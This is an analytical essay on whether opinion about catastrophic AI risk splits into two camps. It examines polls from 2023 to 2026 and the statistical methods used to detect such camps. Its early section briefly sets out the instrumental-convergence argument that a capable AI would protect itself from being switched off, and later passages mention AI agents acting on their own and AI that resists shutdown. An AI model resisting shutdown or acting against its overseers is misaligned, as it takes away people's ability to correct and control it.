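# The structure of public and expert attitudes toward catastrophic AI risk

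## What it means for opinion to split into two camps

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who follow the subject often summarize their view as a single number, "p(doom)", a personal estimate of how likely AI is to end in catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites estimates from effectively zero (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist). These figures are hard to compare because nobody has a standard method for arriving at one, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, and because "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization, or a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over it. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a short statement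 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Much of the concern comes from alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. It is hard partly because nobody can write down what they want in enough detail to cover every situation a system may meet. Some researchers add an argument, called instrumental convergence, that a capable system would tend to protect itself whatever its goal, since it can achieve very little once switched off. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) note in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the word "alignment" also hides disagreements about whose wishes count and what a system should do when people want incompatible things.

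### Where the picture of two camps came from

People often describe opinion on catastrophic AI risk as split into two camps with hardly anyone between them. Usually the camps are "doomers", who think advanced AI could well destroy humanity and want to slow it down, and "accelerationists", who want to build it as fast as possible. Accelerationists call their movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc. They use "doomer" and "decel" (for "decelerationist") as put-downs, according to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Some people instead describe the second camp as sceptics, who doubt that the catastrophe could happen at all. But how likely catastrophe is and how fast to build AI are different questions, so a person can think AI overhyped and still want strict rules for it, or accept a real chance of disaster and want to press on.

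An open letter published in March 2023 helped make the idea of two camps familiar. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Bristow and colleagues recount that some of the criticism came from researchers who also work on reducing AI's harms, and who thought the letter focused on speculative dangers at the expense of damage the industry was already doing.

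Then in November the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. In Prospect, Ethan Zuckerman explained the episode as a debate between doomers on the board and the accelerationists who opposed them. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), a Harvard institute with which Zuckerman is affiliated, summarized the argument as saying that this power struggle will define how the technology evolves. But Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days while Altman was out, fits neither camp. Dazed reported that he had posted that August that he was a doomer and also "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level general AI.

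The academic paper *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also describes "two polarized camps" among AI experts, citing Field's survey. Field inferred two viewpoints from correlations between beliefs, but correlations cannot establish that a population divides into two groups.

### Three versions of the claim

In the simplest version of the two-camp view, most people think an AI catastrophe is either probable or close to impossible, and few hold views in between.

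Another split is between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms, such as biased hiring software, discrimination and the treatment of workers. Both camps are alarmed about AI, but they disagree about which danger deserves the attention and can be very hostile to each other. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

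Some quantitative evidence suggests a divide of this sort among researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) presents a network of more than 6,000 papers in which links fall mostly within AI safety or within AI ethics, and the connections between the two fields are fragile. In the texts compared in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), only the safety literature uses words for catastrophic risk, while bias, fairness, labour conditions and the environment feature far more in the ethics literature. These findings are good evidence that two research communities exist, but weak evidence about what their members believe, because people publish on what they were trained in and what they can get funding for. Someone who writes only about bias may still think extinction worth worrying about. The findings also provide no evidence about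 public opinion.

Even people who argue about AI professionally may not split into just two camps, and where they divide depends a good deal on the question. The forum post *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* counts three sides: doomers, "realists" who care about present harms, and "boosters" who want fast development. Its example is the 2023 Munk Debate on whether AI poses an existential threat, in which Melanie Mitchell, a realist, and Yann LeCun, a booster, argued the same side for different reasons. The post argues that the realists would have joined the doomers if the question had been whether over-regulation is a bigger danger than under-regulation. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, sees two camps within the AI safety community itself, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely".

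In the last version, one political party worries about AI risk and the other dismisses it. Bristow and colleagues, in a revision dated September 2024, saw little sign of this yet, since some people on both the left and the right took uncontrollable AI seriously and others on both sides did not. Two parties could differ consistently on AI risk even if nearly everyone held a mild view.

### The shape of the answers

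Testing any of these versions requires distinguishing four properties of opinion that people tend to confuse. The most basic is the shape of the distribution of answers to a single question. A distribution is bimodal if it has two peaks with a dip between them.

Suppose a survey asks people how much they agree that AI could cause human extinction, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers often publish just the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean. All four populations below have a mean of exactly 3.

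| Percent answering 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | Standard deviation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 50 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 | 1.41 | −1.3 |
| 0 / 50 / 0 / 50 / 0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 6.25 / 25 / 37.5 / 25 / 6.25 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

In the top row every answer lies two points from the mean, so the standard deviation is 2.0, the largest this scale allows. With an even spread, the squared distances from the mean are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. They average 2, so the standard deviation is the square root of 2, or 1.41. The bottom two rows both have a standard deviation of 1.0, even though one has two camps with nobody in the middle and the other is a bell with its peak in the middle.

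A reader who has only the mean and the standard deviation can exclude extreme camps but not moderate ones. If the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, the variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is 1.44. An answer of 1 or 5 has a squared distance of 4 from the mean, so at most 1.44/4, or 36%, of respondents can have given one. At least 64% answered 2, 3 or 4, but the reader can't tell from the two published numbers whether those respondents cluster at 3 or avoid it.

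*Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson, 1996) uses kurtosis to measure this kind of split. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation, minus 3. A normal curve scores 0, and an even split between two points scores −2, however far apart the points are. Kurtosis therefore separates the bottom two rows of the table, which the standard deviation cannot do. For a five-point question, an even easier way to see a split is to print the percentage for each answer.

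A yes-or-no question divides answers into two groups whatever people think, so a 50–50 result is not a sign of two camps. On a scale, the midpoint can combine people who hold a considered moderate view with people who have never thought about the matter. DiMaggio and colleagues left "don't know" answers out of their analysis, reasoning that a lack of knowledge or interest does not moderate anyone's views. Counting those answers as moderate would inflate the middle of the distribution and might hide a real dip there.

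### Beliefs that go together

The next property concerns how answers to several questions are related. People who think AI systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves may also tend to think that catastrophe is likely and that an off switch will not help. A factor is an underlying dimension that researchers infer from answers that vary together in this way.

In a typical factor analysis, the researcher computes the correlation between every pair of questions. A program then looks for a small number of unseen scores, called factors, that would reproduce those correlations. It gives each question a "loading" on each factor, which measures how strongly the question tracks that factor. If a single factor explains all the correlations, the correlation between two questions should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. The researcher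 then decides how many factors to keep and names them after the questions that load most heavily.

The procedure produces one axis or a few, but it doesn't count how many people fall at each point along them. For example, suppose each person in a population tosses four coins and answers a question with 1 plus the number of heads. On average, this gives the bell-shaped distribution in the bottom row of the table. For a second question, each person tosses one of the coins again and answers in the same way. The two answers correlate at 0.75, which would be very high for a pair of survey questions. But this population has no camps, since 3 is the most common answer to both questions, few people answer 1 or 5, and the most common pair of answers is 3 and 3.

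Researchers name the two ends of an axis, and readers can easily mistake those names for groups of people. Field's "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent" may describe two separate groups of experts, or the ends of a line with most experts near the middle. We can only tell which by looking at how experts are distributed along that line.

Opinion can also be divided on every issue without people forming two consistent camps. DiMaggio and colleagues imagined a country in which everyone takes an extreme position on every issue and picks which extreme by coin toss. Opinion on each issue would be as bimodal as possible, but no belief would predict any other. They expected such a country to suffer gridlock rather than civil strife, because its people could organize around only one issue at a time. It would lack what they call constraint, the degree to which a person's opinion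 on one issue predicts their opinion on others.

### Groups of people

Latent class analysis groups respondents, whereas factor analysis groups questions. Kucharský and Visser make this distinction in their contribution to *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands*, and add that the two methods answer completely different research questions.

The researcher first assumes that the population consists of a fixed number of groups, say two. A program estimates how large each group is and how likely its members are to give each answer, choosing the values that make the actual answers most probable. Within a group, the basic model treats a person's answers to different questions as unrelated, so differences between the groups have to account for all the correlation in the data. The researcher repeats this for other numbers of groups and compares the fits, usually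 with a penalty for complexity. *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits*, for instance, tested every number from one to nine on a fifty-item questionnaire.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose instead that each person has a personal chance of saying yes to a question about AI danger, anywhere from 0 to 100%. Chances near 50% are the most common, and the numbers thin out smoothly toward both ends (the density at chance *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)), so the distribution has no gap. If everyone answered three such questions, on average 20% would say yes to none, 30% to one, 30% to two and 20% to all three.

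A model with one class, whose members say yes to each of three questions half the time, predicts that 12.5, 37.5, 37.5 and 12.5% of respondents will say yes to none, one, two and three of them. With enough respondents, the poor fit is clear. A model with two equal classes, whose members say yes 27.6% and 72.4% of the time, predicts 20, 30, 30 and 20%, which fits perfectly. The researcher will therefore prefer two classes and will be tempted to name them "the worried" and "the unworried", although opinion in the population has a single peak, located exactly at the boundary between them.

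Asking more questions helps because a researcher can then compare how well a class model and a factor model fit the same answers. Even then, extra classes may only be compensating for a continuous distribution that is not normal, such as one with a long tail on one side.

Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026), in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, found the same thing with a simpler technique, K-means, which assigns each person to the nearest of a chosen number of centre points. They simulated 2,000 people with six correlated scores drawn from one smooth, single-peaked distribution. K-means split them at the same place on every run, scoring the maximum of 1.00 on a standard index of agreement. On a measure of how well separated the groups were, the split scored 0.26, compared with about 0.82 for data with five real clusters. When they applied K-means to the answers of 8,360 university students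 to six anxiety questionnaires, it produced an extremely stable split into nearly equal halves of low and high scorers, with a separation of about 0.31. Pinto and colleagues interpret this as the algorithm dividing a continuous gradient of severity. K-means is not latent class analysis, but with either method, getting the same groups every time doesn't prove that the groups exist.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because a model that assumes a continuum can fit well even when there isn't one. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes 200 simulated respondents from four entirely separate classes whose answers fit a one-factor model perfectly. To tell classes from a continuum, researchers need evidence from outside the model, such as a visible gap in the scores or a later behaviour that changes abruptly at the boundary between classes.

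### Sorting, and polarization as a process

Sorting happens when people's positions on an issue come to match their party or ideology more closely. It can happen without anybody changing their mind about the issue. Suppose half of a hundred people are worried about AI and half are not, with both halves spread evenly over two parties. If people then switch parties until all the worried ones belong to one and all the unworried ones to the other, the distribution of worry stays the same, and so do the correlations between beliefs about AI. But party now predicts worry perfectly, and a politician can campaign on the issue.

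Something like this seems to have happened in American politics more broadly. In *Partisans without Constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) studied election surveys from 1972 to 2004 and found that people's views on issues had become substantially more correlated with their party, but found little evidence that views on different issues had become more correlated with each other. They concluded that voters had mostly re-sorted between the party labels. But *Pluralistic Collapse*, which draws on 44 years of a different survey and treats opinions as a network, presents evidence that American beliefs have consolidated into broader packages. The findings differ partly because of method and partly because of which opinions are analyzed.

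All four properties describe opinion at one moment. From here on, polarization means groups or individuals moving further apart over time. DiMaggio and colleagues point out that people use the word for both the state and the process, but one survey can at best reveal a divided state. It cannot show whether a deeply divided population is slowly converging or one that broadly agrees is growing more divided. DiMaggio and colleagues also separate polarization from incivility, since how much people disagree is different from how rudely they express it. Name-calling such as "doomers" and "decels" therefore does not by itself show that opinion has split into two camps. Casual impressions are also a poor guide. Baldassarri and Bearman (2007) describe a paradox in which attitudes rarely polarize even though people believe polarization is common.

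### What would settle each version

The full distribution of answers to a question with several response options would show whether opinion splits into believers and sceptics. Two peaks with a thin middle would confirm the split, particularly if they remained after a change of wording and the addition of an explicit "don't know" option. A flat spread or a single peak would refute it, even if the peak were at one end, since that would be a consensus with dissenters. Wording needs attention because results depend heavily on how the question is framed, as Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in their review of surveys, *What Does the Public Think About AI?* They also find that many respondents express a mixture of positive and negative sentiments about AI. That counts against a simple split in general feeling, though someone can be hopeful about AI in medicine and still hold an extreme view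 about extinction.

To test whether opinion splits into one camp worried about extinction from AI and another worried about its present harms, researchers have to ask the same people about both. If the split exists, people who worry a lot about one should worry less about the other, so the two concerns should correlate negatively and relatively few people should score high on both. A clear positive correlation would refute the idea of two camps. Asking "which worries you more?" can't test it, because the question forces a choice on people who may be equally worried about both.

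DiMaggio and colleagues consider opinion split along party lines only when there is a substantial gap between the parties and agreement within each, since a party whose members disagree has trouble taking a common position. Suppose one party averages 3.3 on the five-point scale and the other 3.0, each with a standard deviation of 1.2. A large survey would easily detect that gap, but it is only a quarter of a standard deviation, and two normal curves that close together overlap by about 90%. To show that the parties are moving apart, researchers would have to ask the same question again in later years and find that the gap had grown.

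## How worried the public is, and what the questions measure

Polls on catastrophic AI risk may cover how concerned people are, how likely they think a catastrophe is, how they rank it against other threats, or what they want done about it. The same public can look alarmed on one measure and calm on another.

### Concern

In September 2026 a Quinnipiac University poll asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all, while about 2% gave no answer. The poll followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, also reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

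It is easy to answer "concerned" to Quinnipiac's question, because "could" and "potentially" both allow for a very small chance, and something can threaten human survival without ending it. The word "concerned" also mixes how likely the outcome is with how bad it would be. The research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) raised this objection to a YouGov question about AI ending the human race. Some respondents may have been rating the probability, others the severity, and others how anxious they felt.

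Concern reflects both how likely people think an outcome is and how bad it would be. This matters a lot for extinction because the severity is so extreme. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who is almost sure that AI will not kill everyone can therefore be very concerned without contradiction, and so can someone who thinks it probably will. A question about concern does not distinguish between them.

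Stronger wording seems to lower the share of people who say they are concerned. Early in 2026 YouGov asked how concerned Americans were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 73% in Quinnipiac's poll. YouGov also did not name AI, used an online panel and asked months before the September warnings. But the figures are still lower when YouGov names AI. In its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, both below Quinnipiac's national total. The 73% is probably best understood as the share of Americans who won't dismiss the danger, rather than the share who expect it.

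In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Daily worry may well have grown since then, but it is a much stricter measure than whether people express concern when a pollster raises the subject. Even if three-quarters of the public express concern in a poll, far fewer may worry about AI regularly.

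### Likelihood

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026 about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

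The 63% includes people who answered "moderate". Only 37% chose one of the top two answers. That is close to the result of an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post a month later, in which 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

Results also vary with the wording of the question. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In an earlier poll reported by Android Central, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". "Somewhat likely" is a low threshold, and "destroy humanity" is vaguer than extinction, since a respondent might count a world in which people survive but live badly.

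The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the 2023 open letter asking for a pause, found that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone can agree with this statement while fully expecting proper safeguards.

A deadline makes an even bigger difference. In 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults from Prolific, an online pool of survey-takers, and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. "Not at all likely" was the most common answer. A YouGov poll taken within a few weeks of this one set no deadline, and 44% of its respondents called extinction from AI somewhat or very likely. The polls were too close together for a change in opinion to explain the 35-point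 gap between that figure and the ten-year estimate. The answer scales and the panels differed too, but most people who think AI could end humanity at some point evidently don't expect it soon.

Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were hiding their beliefs for fear of sounding irrational. It asked respondents to guess what share of the population thought extinction was at least moderately likely within ten years, on the theory that people attribute an embarrassing belief to others more readily than they admit to it. The median guess was 13%, not far above the 9% who expressed the belief themselves.

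Worry may have grown, but the 9% in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll and the 63% in Politico's 2026 poll are not directly comparable. Rethink Priorities asked what was "moderately likely" within ten years, while Politico asked about "moderate risk" with no time limit. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% would hardly call it likely but might well call it a moderate risk.

### Priority and salience

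In the October poll for ABC News, 33% saw a high risk of AI causing extinction. More saw a high risk of it hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), or causing people to lose the ability to make decisions without it (62%).

It also comes below other ways for humanity to end. Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, and about 4% picked AI, against 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 adults in August 2025, let people choose up to three causes:

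| Cause of human extinction | Percent choosing it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55 |
| Climate change | 34 |
| A pandemic | 26 |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22 |
| Robots or artificial intelligence | 16 |
| Don't know | 10 |

The polls' rankings can be compared, but the 16% and the 4% cannot, because allowing three choices gives every cause more chances to be picked. AI ranked below the same four threats in both polls. A zombie apocalypse got 3%, which gives some idea of how many answers to such a list are jokes or careless clicks. Both polls predate the warnings of September 2026, so AI may rank higher today. People who rank AI low may still be worried about it, since they can see nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic as all more likely than an AI catastrophe.

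AI had very low salience in the middle of 2026, meaning that it was little on people's minds and had little effect on their choices. In the survey that Jain presents, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not name it. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people notice effects in their own lives, after which opinion can move quickly. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. Another possible reason is that voters name issues on which they expect politicians to do something soon. Either way, it is hard to find two organized camps among voters when 94% of them do not name AI as a top issue.

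### Policy

Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of AI development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47% wanted them to slow down, and fewer than a quarter chose either of the other two. Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing development. Forty-eight percent agreed that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted to continue for the benefits.

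CBS News found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. Quinnipiac's result likewise suggests that many people on both sides of Politico's question, which offered stopping or going ahead, would prefer slower development. Politico's result alone could make the country look divided between those two options.

Support for a pause also depends on how the pollster describes it. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, which Common Dreams reported in September 2026, over two-thirds agreed with a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their bill would ban AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist being shut down, and would halt other advanced development until a new regulator had set safety rules. This pause is more specific than Politico's, because it includes a condition for ending the halt and names a frightening kind of AI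 to ban. In 2023, mentioning opposition to a pause made a smaller difference. Rethink Priorities told respondents that some technology leaders opposed a pause, and 51% supported it, compared with 58–61% across YouGov's wordings.

Regulation is more popular than a pause. YouGov's *AI* (2026) surveyed 1,099 adults in the spring and found that 48% wanted much more regulation of AI, 27% wanted somewhat more, and 4% wanted less. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it. In that poll, 81% also put safety above staying at the forefront of AI innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

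These majorities must include many people who aren't worried about human survival. In Quinnipiac's poll, 25% of respondents were unconcerned about it and 14% did not support the safety standards. Even if all of that 14% were unconcerned, at least 11% of respondents were unconcerned and still supported the standards, so at least 44% of the unconcerned (11 out of 25) supported them. Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, similarly found that respondents supported all six AI policies it presented, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities found that people who expected extinction within fifty years were more likely to support a pause, but the link between that expectation and support for regulation was not robust.

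Someone who favours safety standards may be worried about fraud, children or jobs. Support for regulation is therefore poor evidence that people expect a catastrophe, and those who don't expect one may still support regulation.

### Whether the answers form two camps

If the two-camp claim is right, survey answers should form two peaks with few people in between. The table gives the answers to five questions, ordered from most to least alarmed. The first two questions are about the survival of humanity, and the other three are about AI in general. The third comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

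| Question | Percent, most to least alarmed | No opinion or no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) | 38 / 35 / 14 / 11 | 2 |
| Concern that a technology will end the human race (YouGov, early 2026) | 14 / 26 / 26 / 19 | about 15 |
| More concerned, equally concerned and excited, or more excited (Pew Research Center, June 2026) | 52 / 37 / 9 | 2 |
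| Effects of AI on society, very negative to very positive (YouGov, spring 2026) | 24 / 22 / 17 / 23 / 8 | 8 |
| Feelings about AI, very negative to very positive (YouGov, August 2025) | 19 / 19 / 33 / 19 / 5 | 3 |

Neither question about survival shows a dip in the middle. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share choosing each answer falls steadily from the most alarmed to the least, and about half of respondents chose one of the two middle answers. Answers to YouGov's question about "a technology" peak in the middle. In Politico's poll, the shares rise as certainty falls, from 17% to 20% to 26%. This rules out a large group of near-certain believers with few people just below them in certainty, but there could still be a second cluster at the very bottom, depending on how the remaining 37% divide.

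The spring YouGov survey comes closest to showing two camps. The groups expecting somewhat positive and somewhat negative effects on society were each larger than the group expecting neither, but only by five or six points in a sample of about 1,100. Excluding those who were not sure, the kurtosis is about −1.2, close to the −1.3 of a perfectly flat spread and far from the −2 of an even split between two points. When YouGov asked earlier, in August 2025, how people *felt* about AI, the largest group was in the middle and the kurtosis was about −0.85.

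Leaving out the middle option can make the public look split into two camps. In the October poll for ABC News, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, with almost nobody undecided. Only 17% chose "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good", so about 80% gave one of the milder answers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares this poll with four others and points out that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, as 37% did in Pew's poll.

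Pew has asked its question since 2021, when 37% were more concerned than excited, 45% were equally both and 18% were more excited. The middle has shrunk since then, but so has the excited end, which has halved. If the public were polarizing, both ends would have grown. Nearly all of the movement toward concern came between 2022 and 2023, when the concerned share went from 38% to 52%, and it has barely moved since. (Pew's wording in 2021 was also slightly different, as Roser notes.)

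The share of people recorded as having no opinion depends mainly on whether the survey offers that answer. Pew often includes a "not sure" option, and one of its researchers, Eileen Yam, told 80,000 Hours that the share choosing it reaches the high teens or low 20s on some questions about AI. In YouGov's spring survey, 30% of respondents were not sure whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws.

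Two polls on the speed of AI development suggest how unsure people answer when they have to choose. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, in which 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, 63% said too fast, 19% about right and 2% too slow, with 16% not sure. The "too fast" share is almost identical in the two polls, but the other two answers are less common in Pew's. The eight months between the polls could explain some of the difference, but it looks as though people with no view tend to choose "about right" when "not sure" isn't available.

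Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. Quinnipiac phones randomly generated numbers and Pew recruits its panel at random, but anyone can sign up for YouGov's. Roser left such opt-in panels out of the comparison, citing one in which a fifth of adults under 30 appeared to believe that the Holocaust never happened. Pew then put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, and the figure was 3%. Careless answers of this kind inflate the measured share of people with rare and extreme opinions, so an opt-in poll is more likely to overstate the size of a small group with extreme views than to understate it.

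These shapes are good evidence that people don't fall into two camps by level of concern. They are weaker evidence about whether people are split on the probability of extinction, because someone who puts it at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% may both say they are very concerned. Asking a random sample for the percentage chance of extinction by a given year, with a "don't know" option, would be a much better test.

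### Outside the United States

Americans are among the more pessimistic publics about AI. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans call AI's present impact on society mixed, and those who call it negative outnumber those who call it positive by 35% to 10%. Ipsos' 2026 survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. An earlier review by Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India were often more positive than Americans or Britons, but warned that there is very little survey data from the Global South. These comparisons measure attitudes toward AI in general, and people can be excited about AI products and still fear losing control of the technology. The differences between countries also complicate any claim about "world opinion", since pooling responses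 from an enthusiastic country and a nervous one can produce a distribution with two peaks even if neither country is divided.

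## Whether public worries about AI form separate groups

On single questions about human survival, most people's answers fall between the extremes, but separate groups could still appear across several questions. The people who fear extinction might not be the ones who fear for their jobs, or one group might worry about everything and another about nothing. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people about many dangers.

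### Worries that rise together

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey of 403 American adults by Clearer Thinking, an organization that publishes research and tools on reasoning. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible effects of AI on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The effects included job losses, deepfakes, scams, autonomous weapons, superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems themselves.

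Answers to the 16 questions were positively correlated in all 120 pairs, with an average correlation of 0.48. A person who worried more than most about one item usually worried more than most about the others. A factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for about half of the variance in the answers.

The factor analysis is a convenient summary of the correlations but adds little evidence of its own, because its result follows almost directly from them. Rescaling each of the 16 questions to a variance of 1 makes the total variance 16. If every pair of questions correlates at exactly 0.48, the first factor has a variance of 1 + 15 × 0.48, or 8.2, which is 51% of the total. Each of the 15 remaining dimensions accounts for (1 − 0.48)/16, or about 3%.

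A dominant factor means that people differ mainly in how worried they are overall, but not that they cluster at the two ends. Travis M. averaged each participant's 16 answers. The median of these averages was 2.63, and 75% of participants averaged above 2, the point labelled "somewhat concerned", so a quarter averaged between 2 and 2.63. That narrow band holds about 40% of participants per point of the scale, compared with 36% above it and 12% below it. If people formed separate worried and unworried groups, there would be few people in the middle, but the middle is at least as crowded as anywhere else. There could still be a small cluster of unworried people near the bottom, but not one close in size to the rest.

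The same participants seem more divided about AI's effects on their own lives than about its effects on society. When Clearer Thinking asked about their own lives, 36% chose one of the two lowest levels of concern and 35% chose one of the two highest. When it asked about society, 21% chose low and 55% chose high. Only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society.

Personal traits barely predict how worried people are about AI. Twelve traits, including age, gender, education, income, religiosity and political views, explained only 8% of the variance in average concern, and twelve unrelated traits would explain about 3% by chance in a sample of this size. Women and people who called themselves spiritual were slightly more worried. Conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality (correlation −0.22) and bias (−0.16), but not about the other 14 items. The parties may have moved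 apart since then. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

The 403 participants came from an online recruitment platform and probably know more about AI than the public does, since 74% claimed at least moderate knowledge. The sample is small, but the margin of error on the main result, a correlation of 0.48, is only roughly 0.08 either way.

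A more serious problem is that all 16 questions used the same scale and pointed in the same direction. Some people tend to pick high numbers and others low ones, whatever the subject, and this alone would make every correlation positive. It probably accounts for some of the 0.48, but I doubt that it accounts for all of it.

### Four classes of Americans

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted people rather than questions. They used the answers of 5,255 American adults to a Pew survey from August 2024, whose respondents came from a randomly recruited panel. Their latent class analysis drew on nine questions. Six asked how concerned people were about:

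- bias in decisions made by AI
- impersonation
- misuse of personal information
- inaccurate information
- loss of human connection
- loss of jobs

The other three questions were whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, whether they trusted it to make important decisions, and whether regulation had gone too far or not far enough. None of the nine mentioned extinction or loss of control.

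Rafe and colleagues chose a model with four classes. In the table they run from least to most concerned.

| Class | Percent of adults | Answers to the six questions on concern | Trust in AI for important decisions | Regulation has not gone far enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6 | Widely spread; 46–63% "not at all" or "not too" concerned | 38% trust it | Opinions evenly divided |
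| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5 | 54–76% "somewhat concerned" | 46% distrust it | 44% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8 | 48–59% "very concerned" | 68% distrust it | 65% |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1 | 74–94% "extremely concerned" | 79% distrust it | 67% |

Even taken at face value, these classes do not split the public into two camps, because the largest class lies between the extremes and the two middle classes together contain 60% of adults.

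Rafe and colleagues' four groups of Americans look to me much more like points on a line from low to high concern than like groups that differ in kind, as the researchers argue they do. Three of the groups each correspond closely to a single answer option ("somewhat", "very" or "extremely" concerned). A group that was alarmed about jobs but relaxed about privacy would differ in kind, but no such group appeared.

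The fit statistics also suggest that public worries about AI lie along a line rather than forming separate groups. Rafe and colleagues compared models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures fit with a penalty for complexity, and lower values are better.

| Number of classes | BIC | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114,064 | |
| 2 | 103,665 | 10,399 |
| 3 | 100,067 | 3,598 |
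| 4 | 98,939 | 1,128 |
| 5 | 98,252 | 687 |
| 6 | 97,686 | 566 |
| 7 | 97,584 | 102 |

If the population consisted of four distinct groups, the BIC should stop improving at four classes. It was still improving at seven, the largest number the researchers tried. They chose four because the gains were shrinking and because the five-class model included a class with only 1.5% of the sample. Those are sensible reasons for choosing a convenient summary, but they are not evidence that four groups exist. Attitudes that vary along a continuous scale would produce the same steady improvement, since each extra class divides the scale more finely.

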